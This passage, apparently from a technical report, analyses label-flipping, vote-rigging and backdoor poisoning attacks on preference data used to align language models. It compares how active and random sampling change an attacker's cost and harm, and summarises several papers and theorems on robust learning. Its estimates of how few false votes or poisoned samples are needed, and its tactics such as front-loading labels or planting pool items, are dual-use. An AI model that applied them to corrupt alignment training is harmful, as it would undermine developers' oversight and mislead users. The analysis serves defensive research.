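flips, where $\beta$ is the constant that multiplies the log-ratio in DPO's reward. The bound holds because one flip can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the gradient has length 40, the attacker needs at least 200 flips for an exact match.

The gradient is zero at the model that honest training would produce, and it generally grows as the attacker's target moves further from that model. Because the gradient is a sum over all the labels, doubling the amount of similar data roughly doubles both the gradient at a fixed target and the minimum number of flips. A larger dataset therefore helps against an attacker with a fixed number of labels, but not against one who controls a fixed share. The number of flips actually needed could be much higher than the minimum, and some targets may be impossible to reach by flipping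 labels.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, derive lower and upper bounds on the smallest change to the labels that an attack needs. Their attacker is an annotator who can set labels but can't change the texts, which they consider the most realistic case. They treat the reward as linear in a fixed set of features and let the attacker change the probability of each label instead of flipping it outright.

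Their main finding is that crude attacks can include many unnecessary flips. If a reward model has a single feature, and the responses in every pair differ by the same amount on it, the model learns only from the total number of votes for the response with more of the feature. An attack that adds ten votes for that response and removes six has the same effect as one that adds four, so twelve of the sixteen changes were unnecessary. Kusaka and colleagues find the largest reductions in flips when there are few features relative to the data. This may be true of real reward models, which have thousands of features but may have even more training pairs. The number of flips used in a published attack may therefore overstate the number an attacker needs.

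Defences also need an estimate of how many labels the attacker can flip. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a version of DPO that removes the $K$ pairs whose labels could have the greatest effect if flipped, without trying to identify the false ones. They prove a limit on how far any $K$ flips can move the training gradient from its clean value, but the defender has to supply $K$. Removing honest pairs also introduces error, which Yang and colleagues bound by $4\beta K/N$ for a dataset of $N$ pairs.

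The guarantee limits the damage but doesn't prove that trimming reduces it. Without trimming, $K$ flips can move the average gradient by at most the combined effect of the $K$ most influential pairs, divided by $N$. The general bound for the trimmed version includes this whole quantity as one of its terms. In the paper's experiments, trimming helped most when the attacker concentrated on high-impact pairs, so the value of the defence also depends on which pairs the attacker targets.

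### How the sampling rule affects vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models. A visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site uses all the votes to fit a Bradley-Terry score for each model. Researchers also use votes from such platforms to train reward models. Attackers can often recognise a model from its writing, so hiding the names does not prevent them from voting for or against a particular model.

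*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulates such an attack on about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker votes only when a chosen model appears. Lifting the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to request about 206,000 comparisons to cast them. The leaderboard had 129 models, so if the site drew them evenly, a given model would appear in about one comparison in 65. Random sampling forced the attacker to request many comparisons for each useful vote, though it didn't reduce the harm each vote did.

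However, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) report in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that the site samples new models, and pairs whose relative quality is uncertain, more often than others. They sent 100 automated requests to the live site and got past its bot checks, casting only tie votes to avoid distorting the ranking. Two models that their developer released two days later supplied 20% of the responses, split evenly, so each appeared in about one comparison in five.

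At that rate, 3,127 useful votes would take about 16,000 attempts instead of 206,000. The simulation study estimates that forcing attackers to use a new prompt every time would cost them about $2.20 per attempt. The total cost would fall from roughly $450,000 to $34,000 only because the site shows the model more often. This comparison is rough because it combines a small live sample with the vote count for an established model, but it shows how a sampling rule can reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs without changing the number of false votes required.

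Showing the target less often is only a partial defence. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulates attackers who also vote on comparisons that don't include the target. These votes still affect the target's rank because the site estimates all the models' scores together. With 20,000 rigged votes, attackers who voted only when the target appeared raised it by four places on average, while those who used every comparison raised it by about ten.

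Min and colleagues then reduced how often the target appeared. At 30% of the normal rate, attackers who rigged only the comparisons that included the target raised its rank by at most two places, while those who rigged every comparison still raised it by six or seven. Rigging every comparison raised it by five or six places even when the target never appeared. A reward model shares parameters across pairs, so keeping a sensitive topic out of an untrusted annotator's queue may not fully protect it.

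When the leading models are nearly tied, very few votes can change which one ranks first. Huang et al. (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* gives the count as 2 votes out of 57,477. On MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, changing the top model required removing 2.74%. Huang et al. chose which votes to remove after seeing the complete record, so an attacker who votes as the data arrive would need more votes.

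### Attacks on a learner that keeps asking

In a fixed dataset, a false label affects only the model trained on it. In online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the learner keeps collecting comparisons as it trains, so a false label can also change which comparisons it collects next.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues attacked a learner that requests comparisons only when its plausible reward functions disagree, which is a form of active selection. In their simulation, an agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid where moving right was best. The attacker intercepted the feedback and made every action except moving down look worthless, so the agent learned to move down. The number of feedback items the attacker had to alter grew more slowly than the total number of steps, because the misled learner mostly chose the attacker's preferred action, and the attacker could leave feedback on that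 action unchanged.

Their defence assumes that the attacker can alter only a limited number of answers about each item, and that the defender knows an upper bound on that number. The defender then collects enough answers to outweigh the altered ones. The defended agent chose the best action 97.72% of the time, the same as an agent under no attack. But with the constants listed for the simulation, their formulas require about eight trillion comparisons per item, of which the attacker may alter about five million, or less than one in a million. The result shows that a defence is possible in principle, but it offers little reassurance to someone buying a few labels per pair. The experiment also used a small grid, so it can't show how quickly the same feedback loop would mislead a language model.

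### How large the malicious share is in practice

There appears to be no reliable estimate of the malicious share in real preference annotation. The figures of 0.5%, 4% and 10% in the literature are either settings researchers chose or amounts their attacks needed. When the simulation study of Chatbot Arena appeared in January 2025, the site's operators knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. That is only weak evidence of a low share, because the study found that attackers can escape statistical checks by copying ordinary voting patterns.

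Even careless voting is hard to measure. Zhao and colleagues say they have no way to estimate what fraction of the site's visitors vote at random. They can't infer it from disagreement, because honest annotators also disagree often. In their small study, four motivated students judged answers to open-ended questions with unlimited time and clear guidelines, and their agreement was still low.

The buyer therefore has to assume a value for $m$. A sensible starting point is the largest share of labels that one person, or one team under the same manager, could falsify without help. If forty contractors do equal amounts of work, a lone attacker could falsify 2.5% of the labels and a corrupt supervisor of ten could falsify 25%. For an open platform, the buyer can instead estimate how many accounts an attacker could afford and how many votes each could cast. Either way, the buyer should test the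 decision at several values of $m$, because nobody has measured the true value and a sampling rule may look safe only at 0.1%.

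## Calculating how much harm the same attacker does under each sampling rule

To compare the two rules with a simple model, suppose random sampling needs 10,000 preference labels to reach the accuracy the buyer wants. Melo and colleagues measured savings of 33% and 68%, so active selection would need about 6,700 or 3,200 labels. Each pair gets one label from a randomly chosen annotator, and honest annotators answer independently, choosing the more popular response with probability $p$. Real purchases break all of these assumptions to some degree, so the results are better for ranking threats than for predicting damage.

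### A fixed share of the labels

If malicious contractors give 2% of the labels, they supply about 200 of the 10,000 random labels, 134 of the 6,700 active labels, or 64 of the 3,200 active labels. Their share stays at 2%, so ordering fewer labels doesn't by itself give them more influence.

The smaller order of labels might even help against backdoor attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor and 100 were too few, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. When they fine-tuned an existing model and raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number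 of poisoned examples.

If the same held for preference labels, cutting the malicious labels from 200 to 64 would make a backdoor harder to plant, even at the same 2% share. But Souly and colleagues didn't test preference labels. Their attacker also writes the poisoned text, including the trigger, which an annotator normally can't do. For ordinary false labels, the share probably predicts the harm better than the count does, because honest labels on similar pairs counteract the false ones.

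### A fixed number of false labels

If the attacker instead has a fixed number of false labels to spend, the malicious share is

$$m = \frac{C}{n_{\text{active}}} = s\,\frac{C}{n_{\text{random}}}$$

so it rises by exactly the saving factor. The table takes 250 false labels from reversers, who give the opposite of the honest answer. Its last column shows the reward gap that a model would learn for a pair with $p = 0.7$, which is 0.85 without an attack.

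| Rule | Labels | Malicious share | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.80 |
| Active, $s$ about 1.5 | 6,700 | 3.7% | 0.78 |
| Active, $s$ about 3.1 | 3,200 | 7.8% | 0.70 |

A buyer who insists on keeping the share of false labels at 2.5% has to order 10,000 labels under either rule, which eliminates the saving. If accuracy is the only concern, the buyer can accept a larger share. Reversers shrink the honest majority's lead by a factor of $1-2m$, and the number of labels needed to detect a small lead grows with the inverse square of its size. The 10,000 random labels are therefore as informative as about $10{,}000 \times 0.95^2$, or 9,000, clean ones. At a saving factor of 3.1, active selection could match them with about 2,900 clean labels, or about 3,820 labels if 250 of them are false. Reversers with a fixed number of labels thus reduce the saving factor from 3.1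 to 2.6, or from 1.5 to 1.4 in the other case, so most of the saving remains.

The attacker's number of false labels may not be fixed in practice, either. If the platform limits each account to a few votes a day and collects labels at a steady rate, an order a third smaller finishes a third sooner, so the attacker casts a third fewer votes and their share of the labels stays the same. A smaller order helps the attacker only if they can submit all their false labels before it closes.

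### Pairs that split honest annotators

Now suppose the malicious annotators are partisans who always vote for the less popular response. The expected share of votes for the popular one is $(1-m)p$. The majority reverses when this drops below one half, which happens when

$$m > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

Reversers still need half of the labels, whatever $p$ is.

| Honest preference rate $p$ | Partisans reverse the majority above | Reversers do so above |
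|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 29% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 44% | 50% |

The threshold describes a long-run average, and the majority in a finite sample can be wrong even when the share of malicious annotators is well below it. For example, a buyer might collect 1,000 labels on similar near-ties with $p = 0.55$, all bearing on one question, such as whether people like shorter answers. If all the annotators are honest, the majority is wrong in fewer than one in a thousand such samples. It is wrong in about 8% of samples if partisans supply 5% of the labels, and in about 62% if they supply 10%. If reversers supply 10% instead, it is wrong in fewer than one sample in a hundred.

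A pair's threshold is the same whichever rule selects it, but the rule determines how much of the training data consists of similar pairs. Suppose every pair bears on the same preference, a quarter of the pool has $p = 0.55$ and the rest has $p = 0.9$. In a random sample, the average honest preference rate is about 0.81, so partisans need about 38% of the labels to reverse the overall majority. If a rule selects only the near-ties, they need about 9%. A real model learns about many preferences at once, so this example exaggerates the difference, but rules that select near-ties are still more exposed to partisans than rules that select pairs with wide gaps in quality.

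Melikidze and colleagues favour wide gaps partly because they expect less noise in the labels than from pairs of similarly strong answers. A wide gap also protects against false votes, though it protects the order of the two responses better than the size of the gap. With 10% partisans, a pair with $p = 0.95$ keeps its winner, but the learned gap shrinks from 2.9 to 1.8. For a pair with $p = 0.55$, the gap moves only from 0.20 to −0.02, which is enough to change the winner. A buyer who uses the rewards to train a language model may care about the size too, because training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model.

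A fixed number of partisan votes puts a floor under the label budget. To keep the right majority on pairs with a given $p$, the buyer needs

$$n > \frac{C}{1 - 1/(2p)}$$

which is $11C$ at $p = 0.55$. With 250 false votes spread evenly over the pairs, the floor is 2,750 labels. An order of 3,200 only just clears it, and 300 false votes would be too many. The order of 10,000 could absorb about 900.

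If the model ranks the wrong response higher on a near-tie with $p = 0.55$, the share of people who get the response they prefer falls from 55% to 45%. At $p = 0.9$, the same mistake would lower it from 90% to 10%. A buyer who wants generally good answers can therefore tolerate many mistakes on near-ties, and the extra exposure may do little harm.

There are two exceptions. The model may generalise, so that votes on a thousand close calls teach it to prefer longer answers everywhere, including where most people dislike them. The attacker may also care which of two nearly tied answers ranks higher. For example, two equally good answers might recommend different pension funds. Someone selling one of the funds gains the most from votes on that near-tie, where it also takes the fewest votes to change the result.

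### How far one false label moves the model

Counting votes treats all labels alike, but a label has more effect where the model has little other data. In a linear reward model, a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features. Let $x$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair. The information matrix adds up what all the labels reveal about the weights:

$$\Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top}$$

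where $\lambda I$ is a small term that keeps the estimate stable. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, derive an approximation in which flipping one label moves the estimated weights by

$$\Delta\theta \approx \pm\,\Lambda^{-1}x$$

Flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a constant multiple of $x$, as Yang and colleagues showed for DPO, and $\Lambda^{-1}$ converts that shift into a change in the weights. If the training data contains thousands of recipes and few tax questions, $\Lambda$ is large in the directions that matter for recipes and small in those that matter for tax. Its inverse is therefore large in the tax directions, so a false label about tax changes the weights much more than one about a recipe.

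The predicted gap of any other pair, with feature difference $z$, moves by $z^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}x$. The shift can be large even if the two pairs share no response. This is why, in simulations by Min and colleagues, vote riggers could raise a chatbot's rank by voting on comparisons between other chatbots.

For the labelled pair itself, the movement depends on $u$, the standard error of its predicted gap before the label arrives. It works out at

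$$\frac{u^2}{1+\hat p(1-\hat p)u^2}$$

The table applies this to the five example pairs from the first section. The last column is the difference between the gap the model learns from an honest label and the gap it learns from a false one.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Effect of a flip on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | A: soup recipes | 0.09 |
| Largest gap | C: sum | 0.35 |
| Zhao and Jun's rule | D: drug dose | 0.56 |
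| Parameter uncertainty | B: inheritance tax | 1.6 |
| Random | Average of all five | 0.57 |

The model starts with a gap of 2.0 on the tax pair. A label that agrees with the model raises the gap to about 2.2, while one that contradicts it cuts the gap to about 0.6. A flip there has nearly three times the effect of a flip on a random pair. This follows from the rule's score, $\hat p(1-\hat p)u^2$, which rises with the same $u^2$ that determines the effect of a flip. A label on that pair can move the model a long way, which makes an honest label valuable and a false one dangerous.

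The most-uncertain rule is safest here, although it was the most exposed to partisans who vote on many near-ties. A single label on the soup recipes barely changes the model, because it already has plenty of data on recipes. The danger comes from many votes that push the same way. Buyers could therefore prefer different sampling rules depending on whether they worry more about an occasional false label or a campaign.

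A few votes can have much more influence than the rest. In Chatbot Arena data, Huang et al. used a related approximation to find two votes whose removal changes the top model. In both votes, the model then ranked second had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. When they instead removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. This is an extreme case because the top two models were nearly tied.

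### Why early labels matter more

The information matrix $\Lambda$ grows as labels arrive, so each new label moves the model less than the one before. If the model has a single feature that differs by 1 in every pair, and its predictions are near one half, each label adds 1/4 to $\Lambda$. Flipping one label then moves the weight by about $4/n$ after $n$ labels, which is 0.04 after 100 labels and 0.0008 after 5,000.

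Under random sampling, this early influence fades. If the buyer trains the final model from scratch on all the labels, the first false label counts no more than the last. Under active selection, retraining does not remove the influence, because the buyer has already used the early model to choose the later queries. Suppose an attacker can place 100 false labels in an order of 5,000 and puts them all in the first batch of 500. They make up only 2% of the final dataset, but 20% of the data used to choose the second batch.

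Early false labels probably do the most harm when they leave the model confident and wrong. Under Zhao and Jun's rule, the buyer stops ordering labels for a pair once the winner looks clear. If false labels make the wrong response look like the winner, the buyer may never order the honest labels that might have corrected the mistake. But if they only move a confident prediction back towards one half, the buyer will order more labels on similar pairs under the most-uncertain rule, and most of those will be honest.

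### Getting a false label onto a particular pair

Some attackers want to corrupt one particular pair. Suppose the pool holds 100,000 pairs, the buyer has 5,000 of them labeled, and 2% of the labels are malicious. Random sampling queries a given pair with probability 5%, so a malicious annotator labels it with probability $0.02 \times 0.05$, or 0.1%. If the pair is at the top of the acquisition ranking, active selection almost certainly queries it, so a malicious annotator labels it with probability of about 2%.

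The ratio of twenty is the size of the pool divided by the number of queries. It slightly overstates the difference between the two rules, because random sampling would need more labels to reach the same accuracy. At a saving factor of 1.5, random sampling would query 7,500 pairs, the probability would be 0.15%, and the ratio would fall to about thirteen.

An attacker who can add items to the pool may be able to put them at the top of the active learner's ranking. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, measured this with images and sounds. In one experiment, they hid 500 altered images in a pool with about eight times as many clean ones. Random selection would have picked 12.6% of the altered images. The active learner chose altered images for all 500 of its queries, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 34%, although the annotators labelled everything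 honestly.

The attack worked because the learner trained only a small network on top of a frozen, publicly available one, which turned each image into a list of features. Müller and Böttinger added faint noise that gave all the altered images nearly the same features, even though they showed different things. Labels couldn't resolve the learner's uncertainty about these images, so it kept selecting them for labeling. The attacker needed to know the frozen network but not the acquisition rule. The attack stopped working when Müller and Böttinger retrained the whole network.

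Melo and colleagues also trained small networks on top of a frozen language model, so the design isn't unusual for preference data. Text is probably harder to alter without anyone noticing. A malicious annotator who can also submit prompts would have a second advantage, because they could give false labels to the items they planted. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, describes such a combined attack on classifiers. The attacker places items on the current decision boundary, where the learner is most uncertain, and some of those items are labelled wrongly.

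Active selection can be safer than random sampling when an attacker tries to corrupt a whole topic. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 pairs concern tax. Random sampling with 5,000 labels collects about 50 on tax, while active selection might collect 500 if the model's predictions on tax are uncertain. If tasks are assigned to annotators at random, 2% of the tax labels are malicious under either rule. But if a malicious contractor can pick tasks and puts 40 false labels on tax, those make up 80% of the tax labels under random sampling and only 8% under active selection. The extra queries give the attacker more chances to add false labels, but they also bring in more honest ones. For the same reason, active selection is riskier on topics it rarely samples, where a handful of false labels could outnumber the honest ones.

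### Which attackers remove the advantage

An attacker removes the advantage of active selection if reducing the harm to the level under random sampling would use up the buyer's whole saving. The table applies this test using the numbers above.

| Attacker | What active selection changes | Does the advantage survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversers with a fixed share, assigned pairs at random | Nothing in the share | Yes |
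| Reversers with 250 false labels | Share rises by the saving factor | Mostly: 3.1 falls to 2.6 |
| Partisans with a fixed share | More of the data are near-ties, if the rule seeks them | Yes for wide-gap rules; doubtful for near-tie rules as $m$ nears 9% |
| Partisans with a fixed number of votes | Share rises towards the reversal threshold | Only while $n$ stays above $11C$, for pairs with $p = 0.55$ |
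| Someone who front-loads false labels | The misled model chooses the next queries | Depends on whether the rule asks again |
| Someone who wants one pair near the top of the ranking | Chance of a false label rises up to twentyfold | No, if that pair matters |
| Contractor who picks tasks to capture a topic | More honest labels on topics the rule favours | Yes on those topics; no on neglected ones |
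| Someone who can add items to the pool | The rule may select nearly every planted item | No |

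## Checking the calculation against what has been proved

The harm calculation in the last section used simplified examples, and a clever attacker might do more harm than those examples show. A proved bound covers every attacker who fits its assumptions. Some of the relevant theorems concern classification, where the goal is to predict the right label for each item. Others concern algorithms that learn by repeatedly showing someone two options and recording which one that person judges better.

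Most of these results give orders of growth, which leave out constants and logarithms. If a bound is "on the order of $C$", doubling the number of false labels roughly doubles the bound, but a buyer can't use it to work out how many labels to order.

### The most that active selection can save on honest labels

We can apply the classification theorems by treating each pair as an item and the annotator's choice as its label. The model makes an error when it predicts the response that the annotator did not choose. Let $R$ be the error rate of the best model the buyer could train, measured against honest labels. On a pair with $p = 0.7$, even a perfect model mispredicts about 30% of annotators' choices, so honest disagreement sets a lower bound on $R$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the excess error the buyer will accept. If $R$ is 20% and $\varepsilon$ is two percentage points, the buyer wants a model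 with an error rate of at most 22%.

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, give the standard rates for both ways of sampling. When $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $R$, they are

$$n_{\text{random}} \sim \frac{R}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{active}} \sim \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Both also grow with the complexity of the model. Their ratio, $1/R$, is the saving factor, so active selection saves most where honest annotators nearly always agree.

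*Robust Interactive Learning* (Balcan and Hanneke, 2011) describes an example, devised by Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford in 2009, that shows where the factor comes from. Most of the pool consists of one easy item whose label never varies. The rest is spread over many hard items whose labels are almost coin flips. When $R$ is 10% and $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point, the hard items make up 24% of the pool and $p$ is about 0.58 for each of them. Finding the majority answer on a hard item takes the same number of labels under either rule, but random sampling uses 76 of every 100 labels on the easy item, so it needs about four times as many in total.

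In this example, active selection needs fewer labels only because it concentrates on hard items, the near-ties, and this also exposes it more to untargeted false labels. If an attacker gives 100 false labels without targeting particular items, about 24 fall on hard items under random sampling and almost all do under active selection. If the attacker reads each pair and lies only about hard items, all 100 fall there under either rule. Both rules also collect the same number of labels on hard items, so the harm is the same, and the extra labels that random sampling collects on other items don't reduce it.

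The example also proves that every active learner needs at least on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, where $d$ measures the model's complexity, provided that $R$ is below 25% and $\varepsilon$ is at most half of $R$. Balcan and Hanneke extend this limit to a stronger kind of question, in which the learner shows the annotator a set of items and asks for one with a given label. Using such questions would therefore not increase the largest possible reduction in the number of labels.

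A real buyer may not reach the ceiling, because the active rate also contains a factor $\theta$, the disagreement coefficient. It measures how much of the pool is in dispute among models that are nearly as good as the best one. If each of these models differs from the best on a different 1% of pairs, together they may dispute 10% of the pool, which makes $\theta$ about 10. The guaranteed saving is then a factor of $1/(\theta R)$. At an $R$ of 20% that factor is one half, which is below 1, so no saving is guaranteed, although active selection could still do better than the guarantee.

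In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) prove that when near-ties are scarce, the best active method always needs fewer labels than random sampling once the target error is small enough. They assume Tsybakov's noise condition, which limits how much of the pool can lie close to $p = 0.5$. Their method queries repeatedly to settle the majority answer, but it limits how many labels it uses where the answers look evenly split. The condition may not fit preference data well, because near-ties seem to be common there.

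### How large the error floor is for preference labels

Published agreement rates give a rough range for $R$. Two honest annotators who judge the same pair independently agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If the average agreement over the pool is $A$, the error rate of a perfect model lies between

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad 1-A$$

The lower figure applies when every pair is equally contentious. The upper one applies when the pool contains only unanimous pairs and exact ties.

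| Agreement between annotators | Error floor $R$ | Largest saving factor, $1/R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% to 40% | 2.5 to 3.6 |
| 75% | 15% to 25% | 4 to 6.8 |
| 80% | 11% to 20% | 5 to 8.9 |
| 98% | 1% to 2% | 50 to 99 |

Melo and colleagues put typical agreement at 60% to 75%, and the annotators in *TaP* agreed on close to 80% of pairs. For ordinary preference data, the theory therefore allows a saving factor of about 3 to 9 at best. The real limit is probably lower, because the best model a buyer can train will not match the majority on every pair. The savings of 1.5 and 3.1 that Melo and colleagues measured with human labels are well below it. The last row is hypothetical, but it might describe annotators who check short sums against a worked answer.

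Malicious labels also reduce the largest possible saving factor. Reversers who supply a share $m$ of the labels raise the floor from $R$ to $R + m(1-2R)$. With 5% reversers, an $R$ of 20% becomes 23%, and the largest saving factor falls from 5 to about 4.3. This effect is mild, consistent with the last section's result for reversers, but the calculation assumes that false labels are spread evenly over the order.

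### Why early false labels can do permanent damage

Chen and colleagues study what happens when false labels arrive unevenly. The learner receives items in a stream and decides whether to request a label for each one. They begin with RobustCAL, a standard algorithm that keeps a list of candidate models. It requests a label only when the remaining candidates predict different labels for the item. At scheduled checkpoints, it discards candidates whose error counts exceed the lowest count by too much.

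Suppose two candidates remain, one right and one wrong, and they disagree about every pair in the stream. Honest annotators choose the label predicted by the right candidate 80% of the time. An attacker reverses the first 100 labels and then stops. On average, the right candidate matches 20 of those labels and the wrong one matches 80, so the learner discards the right one. With only one candidate left, there are no disagreements to resolve, so the learner requests no more labels and never detects the error.

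Random sampling keeps collecting labels, so the early attack delays the right answer but doesn't prevent it. After 100 honest labels, the two candidates are tied at 100 matches each. After 1,000, the correct one leads 820 to 280.

This confirms the worry about front-loaded attacks, but only for false labels that come in a burst. Chen and colleagues prove that RobustCAL, with a small change to its rule for discarding candidates, tolerates false labels as long as they never exceed one eighth of the items seen by any checkpoint. Within that limit, it needs about as many labels as it would without an attack and reaches the same accuracy as random sampling. The change makes it harder to discard a candidate that disagrees with the leader about many items. Without the change, the learner can discard the best candidate even when the false labels stay within the limit.

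The 100 false labels in the last section's order of 5,000 labels stay well within the limit if the attacker spreads them evenly, but if they all go into the first batch, they exceed it and the guarantee no longer applies. (The theorem counts items seen rather than labels bought, but the two counts are close early on because the learner buys nearly every label.) Checking the first batch therefore protects an active learner more than checking a later one.

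### An algorithm that never discards a candidate

Chen and colleagues designed CALruption to withstand an early burst of false labels by never permanently discarding a candidate. The algorithm estimates how far each candidate trails the best and uses these estimates to set the probability of requesting each label. It is more likely to request a label for an item on which the leading candidates disagree than for one on which only the weaker candidates disagree. If false labels push the right candidate down the ranking, the algorithm still requests some labels that could restore it.

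The algorithm works in periods, each four times as long as the one before. The fourth period contains 64 times as many items as the first, so even if an attacker corrupts all of the first period, the damage to the estimates shrinks in later periods.

CALruption needs on the order of $C$ more labels than RobustCAL needs on clean data. The last section's formula for reversers implies a similar increase. Under that formula, $n$ labels of which $C$ are false are equivalent to $n(1-2C/n)^2$ clean labels, or about $n - 4C$ when $C$ is small compared with $n$, so it takes about four extra labels to make up for each false one.

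CALruption also has a weaker guarantee on accuracy. False labels can add error on the order of $C/n$, where $n$ is the number of items in the stream, compared with only about $RC/n$ under random sampling. The factor $R$ appears because two good models agree about most items. A false label on an item where they agree counts equally against both, so only false labels on disputed items can change which model looks better.

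The gap between the two guarantees is smaller than it seems, because CALruption examines more items than it labels. The table uses an $R$ of 20% and 250 corrupted items, and ignores constants and logarithms.

| | Random sampling | CALruption |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs examined | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Labels bought without an attack | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Labels bought with the attack | 10,000 | 2,250 |
| Error the attack can add | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

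Against a fixed number of false labels, active sampling keeps most of its saving and has the same extra error as random sampling. If the share of corrupted items is fixed instead, their number grows with the stream. CALruption gets the better guarantee and matches random sampling if that share stays below 1/32, or about 3%, in every period. At a steady 5%, its guarantee allows about five points of extra error, compared with one point for random sampling. The modified RobustCAL would still match random sampling at 5%, so the better algorithm depends on whether the attacker works steadily or in bursts, which the buyer usually doesn't know.

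CALruption compares every pair of candidate models, which is impossible for a neural network. The theorem's constants are also so large that an excess error of ten percentage points requires a stream of more than 70 million items. The bound is useful for seeing how its terms scale, but a buyer shouldn't use it to set a label budget.

A more serious limitation is that Chen and colleagues assume the attacker decides before the stream begins how to answer every possible item at every moment. Such an attacker can plan to lie about everything in the first week but can't react to what the learner asks. Chen and colleagues leave attackers who adapt as an open problem. A malicious annotator who notices that the buyer keeps asking about pensions can change plans. Even under random sampling, an attacker who sees each item could save every lie for the disputed ones, which would remove the helpful factor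 $R$.

The theorems also bound only the average error. If tax makes up 1% of the pool, a model that gets an additional 40% of the tax pairs wrong has an average error only 0.4 percentage points higher. A buyer who worries about one topic needs a guarantee for individual predictions.

### When the attacker knows which labels the learner will buy

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee of that kind. For each new item, the learner either outputs a prediction with a robustness level, such as 1%, or makes no prediction. The prediction is certain to be right as long as the attacker corrupted no more than that fraction of the data, even if the attacker aimed all of the corruption at that one item.

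The active version goes through the pool in order and keeps every model that has made no more mistakes than the attacker could have caused. If the pool has 100,000 items and the attacker may corrupt 1%, a model stays until it has made more than 1,000 mistakes. The correct model can't make that many, so an early burst of corrupted labels can't eliminate it. When the remaining models disagree about an item, the learner requests the item's label. At the end, the learner makes predictions only where all the remaining models agree.

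This tolerance requires many labels. An attacker who knows the queries can corrupt the first 1,000, so the learner gets no honest label until query 1,001. If the attacker can corrupt 10% of the pool, the learner may need 10,000 labels before it gets an honest one. Balcan and colleagues conclude that active selection can save a worthwhile number of labels only when the corrupted fraction is small.

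They also work out a case that puts rough numbers on "small". The items are spread evenly over a ball in $d$ dimensions, and the right model is a flat boundary through it. When the buyer wants an excess error well below the corrupted fraction $\eta$, active selection reduces the number of labels by a factor of about $1/(\sqrt{d}\,\eta)$. With 100 dimensions, that is:

| Corrupted fraction $\eta$ | Approximate saving factor |
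|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 5% | 2 |
| 10% | 1 (no saving) |

These factors overstate the saving for preference data. The theorems on active sampling assume that some model in the class fits every honest label perfectly, which is impossible when honest annotators contradict one another. If the buyer counted honest minority answers as corruption, $\eta$ would be about 20% and the formula would give no saving.

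Taking a majority vote on each pair first could reduce label errors. If 80% of honest annotators prefer one response, the majority of nine labels is right about 98% of the time. But the buyer would then pay for nine labels per pair, and if honest annotators were evenly split, no number of labels would settle the answer.

The attacker in the theorem is stronger than a malicious annotator in that it can change the items as well as the labels. But $\eta$ is a fraction of the whole pool, so someone who falsifies only the answers the buyer pays for could corrupt most of a small order while staying below 1% of a large pool. A buyer who applies the theorem should therefore divide the expected number of false labels by the size of the pool, and also check the result against the size of the order.

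### Regret when the learner chooses both responses

The results so far treat the label as a fixed property of an item. Di and colleagues study the contextual dueling bandit, which is closer to preference learning. In each round, the learner receives a prompt and chooses two responses to it, and an annotator says which is better. A strong adversary can flip up to $C$ of these answers in total.

They measure a learner by its regret, which adds up how far the responses it showed fell short of the best ones available:

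$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\,2r(\text{best}_t) - r(a_t) - r(b_t)\,\bigr]$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, which equals the number of labels, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two responses shown in round $t$. If the best response has a reward of 3.0 and the learner shows two worth 2.5 and 1.0, the round adds 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5 to the regret. Regret stops growing once the learner shows only the best responses.

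For rewards that are linear in $d$ known features, Di and colleagues prove that their algorithm has regret on the order of

$$d\sqrt{T} + dC$$

The first term comes from noise in the honest labels. Divided by $T$, it shrinks as labels accumulate. The second term comes from the attack, and each false label adds the same amount to it. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

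With 10,000 labels, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100. An attack with up to about 100 false labels at most doubles the bound, while one with 1,000 false labels makes it eleven times as large.

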